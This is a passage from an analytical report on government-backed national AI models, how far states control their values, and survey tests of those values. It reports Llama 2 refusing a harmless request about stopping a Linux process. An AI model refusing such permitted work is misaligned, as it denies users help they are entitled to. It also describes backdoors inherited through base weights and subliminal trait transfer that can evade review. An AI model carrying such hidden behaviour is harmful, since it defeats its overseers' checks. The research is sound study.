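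Sarvam was one of the developers that took up this offer. Before it trained its own models from scratch, it released Sarvam-M. Outlook Business' *Sarvam's Indic AI model* describes this as a version of Mistral's open-weight Mistral-Small, retrained for ten Indian languages. India's national champion therefore built on a model from France's. If a base model carries its makers' values, Sarvam-M should have inherited some French ones, though it more probably inherited the values in whatever mixture of web text Mistral had used.

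#### Whether the state has a say

The French state's small shareholding in Mistral and its purchases from the company don't appear to give it any say over what Mistral's chatbot tells the public. A ministry can adapt its own copy of Mistral's model for soldiers and civil servants, but that doesn't change the answer a student in Lyon gets when asking the public chatbot about the ban on headscarves in French schools. Macron's government had strong views on that subject, but as far as the public record shows, it left Mistral to decide how the chatbot should answer.

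Mistral has tended to leave such choices to its customers. The safety rules in the October 2023 paper on its first model, Mistral 7B, are four sentences in an optional system prompt. Under these rules, which don't mention France, the model should help "with care, respect, and truth", avoid harmful or prejudiced content, and promote fairness and positivity. To show the benefit of light restrictions, the paper gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program. Mistral's model explained how, while Meta's Llama 2 refused. This early model's distinctive trait, if it had one, was avoiding needless refusals, which appeals to programmers in any country.

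Unlike India, France has focused on one company that was already attractive to investors. Industrial policy therefore best explains the earlier support. The military agreement adds a security motive, since a foreign supplier or its government can cut off the access an army relies on.

### The United Arab Emirates

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which makes the Falcon models, belongs to Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), named after the UAE's president, makes the Jais and K2 models with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, and Cerebras, an American chipmaker. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a report by researchers from the Washington think tank CSIS and colleagues who visited the country in late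 2024, describes G42's leadership and the government as "deeply interwoven".

The UAE doesn't disclose how much it spends on AI. The CSIS researchers estimate total investment at tens of billions of dollars, perhaps more than a hundred billion, but most of that goes into data centers and shares in foreign companies. Little is public about the cost of the models, though the research council is known to have pledged $300 million in 2024 to a foundation for open-source work on Falcon.

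#### Falcon and Jais 2

Little about Falcon, the UAE's first internationally known model, was distinctly Emirati. TII trained it from scratch, but Chavez reports that TII used mainly English text and Amazon's cloud. Ceron and colleagues found that the training text had the same political leaning as other developers' training text. TII has since added Falcon Arabic.

Jais 2, which MBZUAI and its partners released in December 2025, has a much better claim to reflect the region. Khaleej Times' *UAE launches largest Arabic AI model; here's what Jais 2 can do* (2025) reports that its builders used 600 billion tokens (word fragments) of Arabic, including 17 dialects and more than 427,000 poems. They added 1.6 trillion tokens of English and computer code, so Arabic made up about 27 percent of the total. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) reports a similar share of Indian-language text in BharatGen's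 earlier model, over 25 percent, and presents it as a sharp break with normal practice. Even builders who put their own languages first depend heavily on text from elsewhere, because there isn't enough of their own.

Preslav Nakov, who heads the university's language-processing department, says that sovereign Arabic models ensure "representation, cultural fit, and reliability". His examples are poetry, dialects and switching between Arabic and English mid-sentence, which are matters of fluency and knowledge.

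Jais 2's safety rules go further. According to Khaleej Times, the builders designed them around "regional communication norms rather than Western assumptions". This could mean using polite forms of address, but it could also mean declining to reassure a young man who writes that he is attracted to men, or avoiding criticism of rulers. The region runs from Morocco to Oman, and its people disagree about many things. It is also unclear whose norms would count within the UAE, where only about a tenth of residents are citizens.

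#### From a Chinese base to a domestic one

In September 2025, MBZUAI and G42 launched K2 Think, a model for step-by-step reasoning, mainly in mathematics, science and coding. They built it on Qwen 2.5, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its successor, K2 Think V2, followed in January 2026 and uses K2-V2, a base model that MBZUAI trained itself. MBZUAI (2026) calls the new system "fully sovereign" and says that outsiders can inspect every stage, from the first training text to the final evaluations.

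The change could matter for values, since a builder who starts from Qwen probably inherits some of its leanings, just as Christian and colleagues' reward models inherited leanings from the models they were built on. MBZUAI didn't give values as a reason for the change. In its announcement, it promised more power, openness and independence, and listed results on math and science tests, where an Emirati and a Chinese model should give the same answers.

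Relations with the United States probably explain the change better. Emirati officials told the CSIS researchers that cutting ties with Chinese AI technology was a condition for working with the Americans, who control the supply of advanced chips. G42 said it had scrapped between $1.7 billion and $2 billion of Chinese hardware for this reason. A flagship model built on a Chinese base model would have been embarrassing in front of American partners. The researchers were not fully convinced by the decoupling, partly because G42's Chinese investments had reportedly moved to another Abu Dhabi fund that the same national security adviser oversees.

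The openness of K2 Think V2 still helps people who want to examine its values. If MBZUAI has released everything it describes, a critic can read the example answers and see what the builders rewarded, though this gives the critic no influence over the next version. No one outside Sarvam can examine Sarvam's specification in this way.

#### Influence and oil

Of the three states, the UAE has the most direct means of controlling a model, because it owns or founded the builders and no independent shareholders or elected opposition would stop it. CSIS also mentions a *Wired* article on covert surveillance of journalists and human rights activists by the Emirati government and the company DarkMatter, large parts of which G42 reportedly absorbed. This is a reason to watch how Emirati models discuss the government, though it isn't evidence that anyone has trained them to flatter it. The models'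 open weights would make such training easier to find and undo.

The stated reasons for the spending are economic and diplomatic. Officials told the CSIS group that they want AI to produce 20 percent of the country's non-oil output by 2031. Fast Company ME's *The UAE’s big bet on openness is paying off*, which TII republished on its site, calls the open models a "strategic national asset" and a means of soft power. Faisal Al Bannai, the research council's secretary general, said when Falcon 2 launched that "we can still punch way above our weight". The university's researchers have also helped to build a Hindi model, Nanda, and a Kazakh one, Sherkala. Building models for India and Kazakhstan makes more sense for a program that seeks customers and friends abroad than for one devoted to Emirati values. At home, G42 also works with OpenAI, including on a version of ChatGPT adapted to the UAE.

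### How much of this is about values

In Taiwan, by contrast, the worry about values came first. In 2023 its government launched TAIDE, a model meant partly to counter Chinese chatbots, which Chinese law requires to follow "core socialist" values. A separate Taiwanese model had shown that the problem could also arise at home when it gave the date of National Day as 1 October, which is China's. The TAIDE team took Meta's Llama and retrained it on Taiwanese government and media text. According to Chavez, the project cost $7.4 million, less than a hundredth of the IndiaAI budget.

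If India, France and the UAE had mainly wanted models with national values, they could have done something similar for a similar price. They would also have needed to specify those values and test for them. India has instead funded 20 models from 12 organizations without giving them a common specification, so two Indian national models may well answer the father differently. France has backed a company that lets customers adapt its models to their own purposes. The UAE's "fully sovereign" flagship model is built for mathematics and science. These choices make sense for governments that want an industry, a secure supply or a reputation.

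The comparison is limited because shaping a model's answers costs so little that a government could care about it a great deal and spend hardly anything on it. India's officials may also gain more influence as users than they have as funders. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam partners with the Government of Maharashtra to deploy Indus* describes plans for about 2,500 state officials to use the company's assistant for research and first drafts of official replies. Such a customer can ask for changes, and a company that hopes to sell to other states has good reason to consider them.

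| | India | France | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Central government, with private investors in Sarvam | Mostly private investors; the state adds capital, contracts and computing | State bodies and state-linked companies |
| Who builds | Sarvam, BharatGen and ten other organizations | Mistral | TII; MBZUAI with G42 and Cerebras |
| Main models | Sarvam-30B and 105B, Param2 17B, Chariot-1 | Mistral's commercial and open-weight models | Falcon, Jais 2, K2 Think V2 |
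| What "values" mostly means | Fluency and knowledge; BharatGen's director also wants Indian values in post-training | Privacy and European independence; Mistral's chief executive also claims a cultural difference | Arabic fluency and knowledge; regional norms in Jais 2's safety rules |
| Who decides contested answers | Developers' staff, with only general conditions from the government | Mistral and the customers who adapt its models | Developers' staff, in institutions close to the state |
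| Published rules of conduct | Sarvam has an internal specification, apparently unpublished | A four-sentence optional prompt with the first model | Training materials for K2 Think V2; only a general description for Jais 2 |
| What best explains the spending | Industry, and since mid-2026 security | Industry, then defense | Economic diversification, influence abroad and access to American chips |
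| Recent step | Chariot-1 and the Token Factory dispute, November 2026 | Armed forces agreement, January 2026 | Move to a domestic base model, January 2026 |

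## How much control a government gains by building, adapting or customizing a model

India, France and the UAE have mostly let developers decide how their models answer contested questions. If one of these governments decided to intervene, its power to do so would depend on whether the developers had trained their model from scratch or adapted an open-weight one. A government can also ask a foreign company for a localized model, which is a version of the company's model adapted to one country. The company keeps the underlying model.

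Control over a model's values has three parts, and a government can have one without the others. It can set the values if the model gives the judgements the government chose, even on questions that the training examples don't cover. It can check them if it can examine the training text, the parameters and a large sample of answers without trusting the supplier. It can keep them if it can still run and modify the version it approved after the supplier withdraws or replaces that version or changes the terms.

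A ministry that rents a chatbot and writes the system prompt determines some of the answers. It can't check how the company trained the model, and it keeps very little if the contract ends. According to CNAS, most countries with model projects understand sovereignty as the ability to run, modify and govern a model at home, without depending on a foreign firm's servers or license. That ability lets a government influence the model's answers and keep using it, but the government can do both for years without knowing what went into the model.

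### Training from scratch

Training from scratch does best on all three tests, because the builder controls every stage. The builder owns the parameters, so no supplier can withdraw them. It also has the training text, so if the model gives an odd answer about whether children must support their parents, engineers can search for documents that may have caused it. CNAS counted 21 from-scratch projects in June 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2024.

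Setting values this way is difficult, partly because a team usually gets only one attempt. The South Korean mobile operator SK Telecom built its A.X K1 model in about four months, and its *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan for roughly 75 days of training on 1,024 NVIDIA processors. If the trained model had nearly always told people they owed their parents nothing, the team could hardly have started again with different text. It would have written new example answers, as a team adapting someone else's model would.

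Most of the available text is also foreign. Upstage, a South Korean startup, trained its Solar Open model on 19.7 trillion tokens. According to its *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), 13 trillion of these were general English text and 1.1 trillion, less than 6 percent, were general Korean text. Upstage raised the Korean share to about half in a smaller training stage before post-training. For the next version, it made English more than 80 percent of the main mixture, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). The new mixture did better than the old one on every group of benchmarks, including the Korean ones. Upstage had changed several things at once, but a team judged on these scores has little reason to return to the old mixture.

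English text doesn't necessarily carry American values, but *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites evidence that mostly English training text can tilt a model towards Western values, possibly even when it works in other languages. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values persist in Chinese models too, although Chinese developers have far more text in their own language than any Korean team does.

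Post-training requires example conversations, and translated examples can import foreign answers directly. An American advice column translated into perfect Korean still gives the same advice. *GLAN-QnA-KR* (2026) counts only three open Korean collections with more than 100,000 entries. One is a translation, and a language model generated the largest.

Developers fill much of the remaining gap with text written by other models. Upstage generated 4.5 trillion tokens with its own earlier model and with open models from other developers. SK Telecom used a group of open models, some of them its own, to rewrite difficult documents as step-by-step reasoning. It also had "teacher models" write explanations of chosen topics to draw out the knowledge stored in their parameters. Much of this text concerns mathematics, science and code, where national values hardly matter. They matter more in an explanation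 of a war or a family law, where the emphasis depends on the model that writes it.

### South Korea's dispute over "from scratch"

The South Korean government has had to decide how much foreign material a model can contain and still count as the country's own. Its Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project gives competing companies processors and data, and eliminates some of them at each stage. According to Digital Today's *'From scratch' debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, the Ministry of Science and ICT defined an eligible model as one for which domestic developers do everything from design to base training, which rules out fine-tuned foreign models.

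On 15 January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, part of the company that runs South Korea's best-known search engine. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) reports that Naver would have advanced on scores alone. But to process images and sound as well as text, its model used encoders, which convert pictures or audio into signals that the language model can use, and Naver had taken the parameters of its vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shocked by Elimination from National AI Project* reports that this encoder made up about 12 percent of the model. Naver compared it to an optic nerve, which passes signals to the brain without doing the thinking.

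In a briefing transcribed in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), the ministry said that a team must initialize its parameters, meaning start them afresh, and then form them through its own training. It also said that using an outside encoder was common practice, and that the problem was Naver's decision to leave the parameters frozen. These two explanations don't quite match, because a team that trained Alibaba's parameters a little further would have answered the objection about freezing but would still have started from someone else's work. The ministry promised more specific standards, with scores that depend on how much of the training a team does itself.

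At the same briefing, reporters asked whether the ministry had held the other teams to the same standard. It replied that Upstage and SK Telecom had met the requirements for design and training. Evaluators had criticized how both companies credited open-source work, but the ministry treated this as an ethical shortcoming and not as grounds for failing them.

If the ministry wants models to have Korean values, it probably excluded the less important foreign component. A borrowed vision encoder may affect what a model detects in a photograph of a wedding, but it is unlikely to determine whether the model answers that children owe their parents support. Text generated by other developers' models is more likely to affect that answer, and Upstage and SK Telecom both passed after using it.

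The rule makes more sense as protection against dependence. Industry experts worried that Alibaba might change Qwen's license, and the ministry required any open-source component to be "free from external control and interference". Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that the rights to modify and operate a model matter most, and that a team with them needn't start from scratch. His standard would let a government keep a model whose original training it couldn't check.

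The second evaluation, in August 2026, gave more weight to independence and usability. Experts also reviewed minimum standards of technical, policy and ethical independence, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026). The domestic benchmark covered mathematics, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and instruction following. None of these categories measures whether a model's moral judgements are typical of Koreans. The ministry then cut Motif Technologies, a startup that had joined after the first round, despite its top score on the global benchmark. It plans to choose two finalists in February 2027. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate program for more advanced models will begin a month later, and that nobody yet knows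 how the two programs will divide the work.

The companies in the project set most of their models' values. Upstage wrote a safety policy with 38 categories of risk, including hate speech and political manipulation. It trained Solar Open to give balanced information on political controversies and to treat Korean historical events and social issues in what it considered a culturally appropriate way. The ministry could press Upstage for changes because it controls the company's support and Upstage must obey South Korean law. It has much less influence over OpenAI or Alibaba. Training models from scratch has therefore given South Korea more power to set their values, but its companies hold most of that power.

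### Adapting an open-weight model

Adapting a model takes much less computing than training one from scratch, because the builder keeps most of the original work. Singapore's team based one of its SEA-LION models on Meta's Llama and trained it on a further 200 billion tokens, compared with the roughly 15 trillion that Meta had used. By Lu and colleagues' figures, this took about 76,000 processor-hours, while training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 took 6.4 million. The example question-and-answer pairs were still mostly in English, with 12.3 million against 4.5 million in Southeast Asian languages.

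*Inherited Weights* (2026) lists five things that an adapted model takes from its base:

- most of its factual knowledge, since attempts to add facts by fine-tuning make a model more likely to invent things
- the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that the model reads
- associations, cultural defaults and opinions
- hidden contents, such as memorized text or a backdoor, meaning behavior that someone planted and that appears only after a particular trigger
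- the license

The item about opinions is the most open to dispute, given Bhatia and colleagues' findings on fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can certainly reverse a particular judgement. For *Geometry of Values* (2026), researchers trained two small Llama models, with one and three billion parameters, to rank one ethical value above another. Prompts had worked unevenly, especially in Hindi and where they opposed the model's usual preference. Instructions alone couldn't overturn entrenched preferences even in OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, but fine-tuning could change them in the small models. The researchers then isolated the change by subtraction:

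v = parameters after fine-tuning − parameters before

The researchers removed the part of v that only made the model better at following instructions. Adding the rest to a model gave it the preference, and subtracting it reversed the preference. In most cases on the larger model, this method worked at least 96 percent as well as full fine-tuning. A government that holds a model's parameters could therefore switch the model's priorities on a contested question without retraining it.

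These results concern only the values that the researchers trained and tested. A base model's other leanings can survive, as they did in Christian and colleagues' reward models. Those built on Llama gave higher scores to words associated with "agency", such as ability and achievement, while those built on Gemma favored "communion" words, such as warmth and connection. An Indian team might thus train a Llama model to defend a daughter's right to marry across caste, test only that question, and miss that the model also treats care of parents as a matter of individual choice.

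The training method also affects a model's values. When Bhatia and colleagues kept the preference data the same and changed only the algorithm that learned from it, the models ended up with different values. Approving the data is therefore not enough for a ministry to determine a model's values.

An adapted model is easier to check than a rented one because the builder can run any number of tests on its own machines. But most so-called open-source models come without full details of their original training, as Lu and colleagues point out, so officials can't look up why a base model leans as it does. They have to discover its leanings by questioning it in every language it will use, on subjects far from those in the new training examples.

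### Values that pass through generated text

Some traits can pass from one model to another through text that doesn't mention them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments, by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. In one, they told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes chose cats.

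Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, found the same effect in ordinary prose. They told a teacher model to love a particular animal, then had it reword sentences without changing their meaning. Training on the rewordings made student models up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer that animal, even when the sentences expressed dislike of it. An official who read every line would have found nothing to object to. Testing for the expected trait may not be enough either, because in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) some students picked up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

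The effect has limits that matter for national models. It works mainly when teacher and student start from the same parameters, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), because the student learns an internal shift in the same direction as the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect also may not extend from a simple preference, such as a fondness for cats, to something as complex as a view on caste.

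A Korean team that trains from scratch on text written by Qwen therefore probably avoids this hidden transfer. Its model can still pick up opinions visible in the text, as Bhatia and colleagues' model picked up a chatbot's neutral tone on immigration. The risk is greater for a team that adapts Qwen with LoRA on examples Qwen wrote. That team would be wise to have people write the answers on contested subjects.

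### Keeping an adapted model

A government can keep an open-weight model unchanged. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), which used LG's K-EXAONE and Google's Gemini to simulate Korean survey respondents, notes that anyone can fix a version of an open model and rerun it indefinitely, while a company's hosted model can drift. Meta couldn't remove a copy of Llama from a ministry's computers, though the license would still bind the ministry. The copy also becomes outdated. Lu and colleagues observe that the major companies replace their models within months to about a year. A government that stays with its old base model keeps the values it approved but gradually loses users to better chatbots. If it moves to a new base, it has to find and correct a new set of leanings. MBZUAI ended its dependence on Alibaba's base model by building K2 Think V2 on its own, but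 few governments can afford to do that.

### OpenAI's localized models

In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, which offers governments a version of ChatGPT adapted for their citizens and help with data centers. OpenAI (2025) promised "AI of, by, and for the needs of each particular country". Partner countries would also invest in Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure project, and so support "continued US-led AI leadership".

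OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, published on 6 February 2026, sets out the company's rules for such adaptations. It says that AI should respect local laws and reflect "cultural norms and values". But a client government cannot override certain limits in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. No deployment may enable persecution, mass surveillance, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. No one may use the models for manipulation or large-scale exclusion, or to erode participation in civic life. OpenAI also commits to protecting users' privacy.

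OpenAI makes further promises about products it offers directly to the public, such as ChatGPT. Users must have easy access to safety-critical information. Localization may change language or tone, but not the substance or balance of facts. If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, OpenAI must state in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, and identify anything it has added.

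The young man in the earlier example asks whether there is something wrong with him because he is attracted to men. A localized ChatGPT would break the rule on facts if it told him that homosexuality is an illness. It is much less clear whether it could tell him that homosexuality is immoral on the grounds that most people in his country think so, because the rule protects facts and his question is partly about values. If the law forbade a reassuring answer, OpenAI would at least have to tell him that it had withheld something.

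OpenAI describes a far less contentious pilot that adapts ChatGPT for students in Estonia, using the local curriculum and teaching methods. The adaptation mainly requires fluency and knowledge, although a history curriculum also contains judgements, for example about Soviet rule.

### The UAE version of ChatGPT

On the day OpenAI published its rules, the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI and Abu Dhabi's G42 were fine-tuning a version of ChatGPT for the UAE, with the local Arabic dialect and possibly restrictions on content (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). An unnamed person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. That person is the only source for this claim, which describes what the client wanted while the companies were still settling the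 details and doesn't show that OpenAI agreed.

If OpenAI did agree, its own rules might allow it. OpenAI officials told Semafor that the version was for the country's government. The company's promise not to alter the balance of facts covers products it offers directly to consumers, so as worded, it may not cover an assistant for Emirati officials. The ban on manipulation would still apply. A political slant is also less troubling in a civil servant's assistant than in a public chatbot, since officials already have to represent their government's position. It would be more serious if the assistant drafted answers to citizens who didn't know where the slant came from.

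UAE residents would keep access to the global version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI planned to restrict only for content that Emirati law prohibits. Albergotti argues that governments will find AI harder to control than social media because people can run small open models on their own phones. The UAE could therefore control every answer its official chatbot gives without controlling the answers residents get from other AI systems.

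### Who is sovereign over a localized model

OpenAI has the final say over a localized ChatGPT, within limits that the US government sets. The client government can request a dialect, a curriculum or a restriction, but OpenAI decides whether the request fits its Model Spec, which it can revise. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* reports that OpenAI also works with the US government, which has export-control powers, to decide where its technology may go.

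A rich client has some leverage. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and in February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was looking for another $50 billion, some of which might come from Abu Dhabi. Estonia can't bargain this way. But even the UAE can only persuade OpenAI or walk away. It could fine-tune Falcon itself, but it can't fine-tune OpenAI's model against the company's wishes.

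This arrangement may sometimes be better for the public. One stated aim of OpenAI for Countries is to prevent governments from using AI to "amass control", and an Emirati critic of the monarchy might reasonably prefer OpenAI's limits to none. But that critic has no vote in OpenAI's decisions and little say in the Emirati government's.

Localization gives a government the least assurance of keeping its system. Lu and colleagues warn that a vendor may change its prices, alter how the system performs or suspend it without notice. The US order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed that the danger is real. A government that lost its localized ChatGPT would still have its curriculum, its test questions and any example answers it had written. It could use these to adapt an open-weight model, so it has good reason to insist on owning them.

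The table below applies the three tests to a government that can direct the developer, which the Indian and French governments barely can.

| Route | Set the values | Check the values | Keep the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | At every stage in principle, though most available text is English or the work of other models | Best access, to training text, parameters and answers, but far too much text to read | Yes, while the country has the processors and staff to run the model |
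| Adapting an open-weight model | Largely, on subjects that the new training covers; other leanings may persist | Unlimited testing, but usually no access to the original training text | Yes for the downloaded version, under its license; better versions depend on the supplier |
| Localizing a foreign company's model | Only within the company's rules | Mainly by questioning the model and reading what the company discloses | No; the company or its government can change or end the service |

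## Whether national models express their nation's values

A government can control how developers train a model and still end up with answers that don't resemble its people's. Researchers have tested this either by asking models factual questions about a country or by comparing the models' moral judgements with survey responses from people there. Models built in a country often answer factual questions about it less accurately than a large American model does. On moral questions, most models answer more like Americans or northern Europeans than like anyone else, wherever they were built, although models from different countries differ more on politics.

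### Knowledge of the country

Chae and colleagues tested ten models on their exam-style questions in six languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 87.59 percent of the Korean questions right. HyperClovaX, which Naver trained mainly on Korean text, scored 15.87 points lower. In Thai, GPT-4o beat Typhoon, from the Thai company SCBX, by 26.87 points. Chinese was the only language other than English in which a domestic model came first, with Alibaba's Qwen2-72B narrowly beating GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

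| Model | French | Chinese | Korean | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, US) | 98 | 82 | 88 | 73 |
| Mistral-123B (Mistral, France) | 95 | 68 | 57 | 56 |
| Qwen2-72B (Alibaba, China) | 90 | 85 | 56 | 64 |
| HyperClovaX (Naver, South Korea) | 90 | 54 | 72 | 47 |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta, US) | 82 | 46 | 38 | 47 |
| Typhoon 8B (SCBX, Thailand) | 86 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

Domestic training seems to help large models. The French, Chinese and Korean models each beat the other two in their own country's language, and HyperClovaX led by more than 14 points in Korean. A Korean ministry that had ruled out American suppliers would have had good reason to choose HyperClovaX.

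Typhoon's result is more discouraging. SCBX adapted the model from Meta's small Llama 3, yet it answered slightly fewer Thai questions correctly than Llama 3 did. Its small size explains much of the gap between its score and GPT-4o's, but the extra Thai training doesn't seem to have improved its knowledge of Thailand much.

The native speakers who rated the models' fluency also rated, on the same scale of 1 to 5, how well longer answers about customs fitted local norms. One question came from a business traveler who wanted to avoid touching Thai colleagues in ways they would find improper. GPT-4o scored higher than every home model outside the United States, with 4.8 against HyperClovaX's 4.3 in Korean. HyperClovaX led by 4.7 to 4.3 when the models had to continue a passage from a well-known Korean novel, but each language had only two or three raters, so one person's extra point could account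 for that difference. In the same study, several national models gave harmful answers to manipulative prompts more often than Llama 3 did.

In tests that India's IT ministry published as *Inspect India Evals* (2026), Sarvam-M scored 60 percent on Indian history, law, health and farm policy, while the best foreign model scored 30 percent. The difference isn't statistically significant. The ministry had written 300 such questions but used only five in this pilot, and a small Llama model, which was also one of the five models tested, graded the answers.

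The ministry's test for stereotypes about caste, religion and gender is closer to a test of values. A typical question describes two people without enough information to tell which of them did something, to see whether the model guesses from their caste. Google's Gemma 2 avoided the stereotype in all five questions and Sarvam-M in three. Five questions are also too few to rank the models. But the ministry chose to reward the equality that India's constitution promises, and a model that expressed the common Indian view of caste would score badly.

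### Chinese models and American answers

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* describes the first large test of whether Chinese models answer moral questions as Chinese people do. The researchers gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires, 20 times each. The first was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which respondents rate how well each of 36 statements describes them, including one about teaching children loyalty to their country. The second was a set of 19 items from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, in which respondents rate actions such as divorce and the death penalty from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). About 500 people from each country had answered the first questionnaire, and more than 2,300 from each had answered the second.

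To compare a model with a person, the researchers rescaled each set of answers so that zero was that respondent's own average. They then treated the answers as coordinates and calculated the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

Suppose the survey covered only divorce, casual sex and the death penalty, and a model's rescaled answers were (1, 0, −1). These answers rate divorce as more justifiable than the model's average and the death penalty as less. If one population's answers are (1, −1, 0), the products of the matching answers add up to 1. Each list's length, the square root of the sum of its squares, is √2, so the similarity is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5. A second population with the answers (−1, 1, 0) gets −0.5. The score runs from 1 for the same pattern to −1 for the opposite one. Because the answers are rescaled, the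 score measures which actions people condemn more than others and ignores how harshly they condemn the actions overall.

All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese respondents. Five models refused to rate some actions, such as abortion, so the World Values Survey result comes from the other 15. Their similarity to Chinese respondents was on average 0.30 lower than their similarity to American ones. This gap was only 0.03 smaller in models made in China, which implies a gap of about 0.32 for American models and 0.29 for Chinese ones. The moral foundations questions gave no evidence that a model's origin changed the gap.

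Asking the World Values Survey questions in the respondents' language, or telling the model that it shared their nationality, raised the similarity between its answers and theirs about five times as much as coming from the same country did, though all three effects were small. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) cites a more encouraging audit of GPT models. Without a country named in the prompt, the models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country brought later versions of GPT-4 closer to that country's survey answers in 71 to 81 percent of cases, though a substantial gap remained. A government that wants such a change can get some of it by adding one line to a system prompt, without building a model.

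Sexual morality and punishment accounted for much of the difference. Models and Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. Chinese models were, on average, slightly more accepting of homosexuality than American ones. On the other questionnaire, the main difference was over care, or avoiding harm to others, which Americans and the models rated above everything else. The researchers suspect that English training text and the common practice of rewarding "harmless" answers gave both the Chinese and American models these priorities.

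Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, used a different questionnaire and reached a similar result. The questionnaire, designed by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, places a culture on six scales, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. They compared eight models with six countries. When the prompt didn't mention a country, five of the models were closest to the United States. DeepSeek V3.1 was closer to the United States than OpenAI's GPT-5 was, and DeepSeek's models were on average more than 40 points per scale away from China. Mistral's model was not close to any of the six countries, including France. When the researchers told the models to answer as French people, all eight were closer to the United States than to France.

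The other two models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, were closest to Iran. It is implausible that OpenAI and Meta have Iranian values, so the answers probably reflect accidents of the questionnaire's wording as well as values. Ten of the 24 questions also drew much the same answers whatever the model or prompt, so the country rankings depend on a small number of questions.

### Evidence that origin matters

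The main evidence on the other side concerns politics. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, as a user might when looking someone up, instead of asking for opinions. Each model then rated, in a new conversation, how favorable each of its own descriptions was.

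The differences between regions were large. Chinese models answering in Chinese rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much less favorably than American models answering in English did, and rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favorably. Jais, from the UAE, and Silma, from Saudi Arabia, were at the conservative and nationalist end, and rated figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups lower than other models did. Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, was at the opposite end when it answered in French or Spanish.

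This doesn't necessarily contradict the survey results, because a model can approve of divorce and still disparage a dissident. In China, censorship of political answers probably explains part of the difference. Censors focus less on private morality, so on those questions Chinese models may keep what they learned from international training text.

The study also compares models only with one another. Jais differed from GPT-4o in the direction an outsider might expect of a Gulf model, but the researchers didn't ask any Emiratis what they thought of these politicians. A model can reflect the political tone of its makers, or of the region's newspapers, without matching the judgements of the people who live there.

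Models from the same country also disagreed with each other. Google's Gemini rated progressive figures much more favorably than Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. Among Chinese models, Baidu's gave higher ratings to advocates of central planning, and Alibaba's to figures associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu was aiming at the domestic market and Alibaba at international rankings. If so, a company's intended customers may affect its model as much as its nationality does.

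*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* reaches a stronger conclusion on weaker evidence. Two American and two Chinese models accepted or rejected claims from a debating website, such as that governments should ban unpaid internships. On all six Hofstede scales, the two groups of models differed in the same direction as the two countries' people. But this comparison included only claims on which the two groups of models had disagreed. That selection guaranteed some difference but not its direction, so the matching direction is still some evidence. When the researchers included every relevant claim, Qwen's answers still fitted the Chinese pattern, but DeepSeek's were as hostile to hierarchy as the American models' and the most indulgent of the four.

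Open-ended writing may reveal more about a model's values than questionnaires do. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) describes a study by Karinshak and colleagues in which Chinese and American models each showed some of their home culture's values. The researchers warned that simple question-and-answer tests could miss these differences.

### Indonesian, Arabic and European models

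Comparing an adapted model with its own base is the simplest way to see what national training adds. *Pancasila-Dilemmas* (Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) does this with Sahabat-AI, an Indonesian version of Google's Gemma 2. GPT-4o turned Indonesian news stories into 1,834 dilemmas, each with four possible responses and no correct one, and five Indonesians answered each dilemma.

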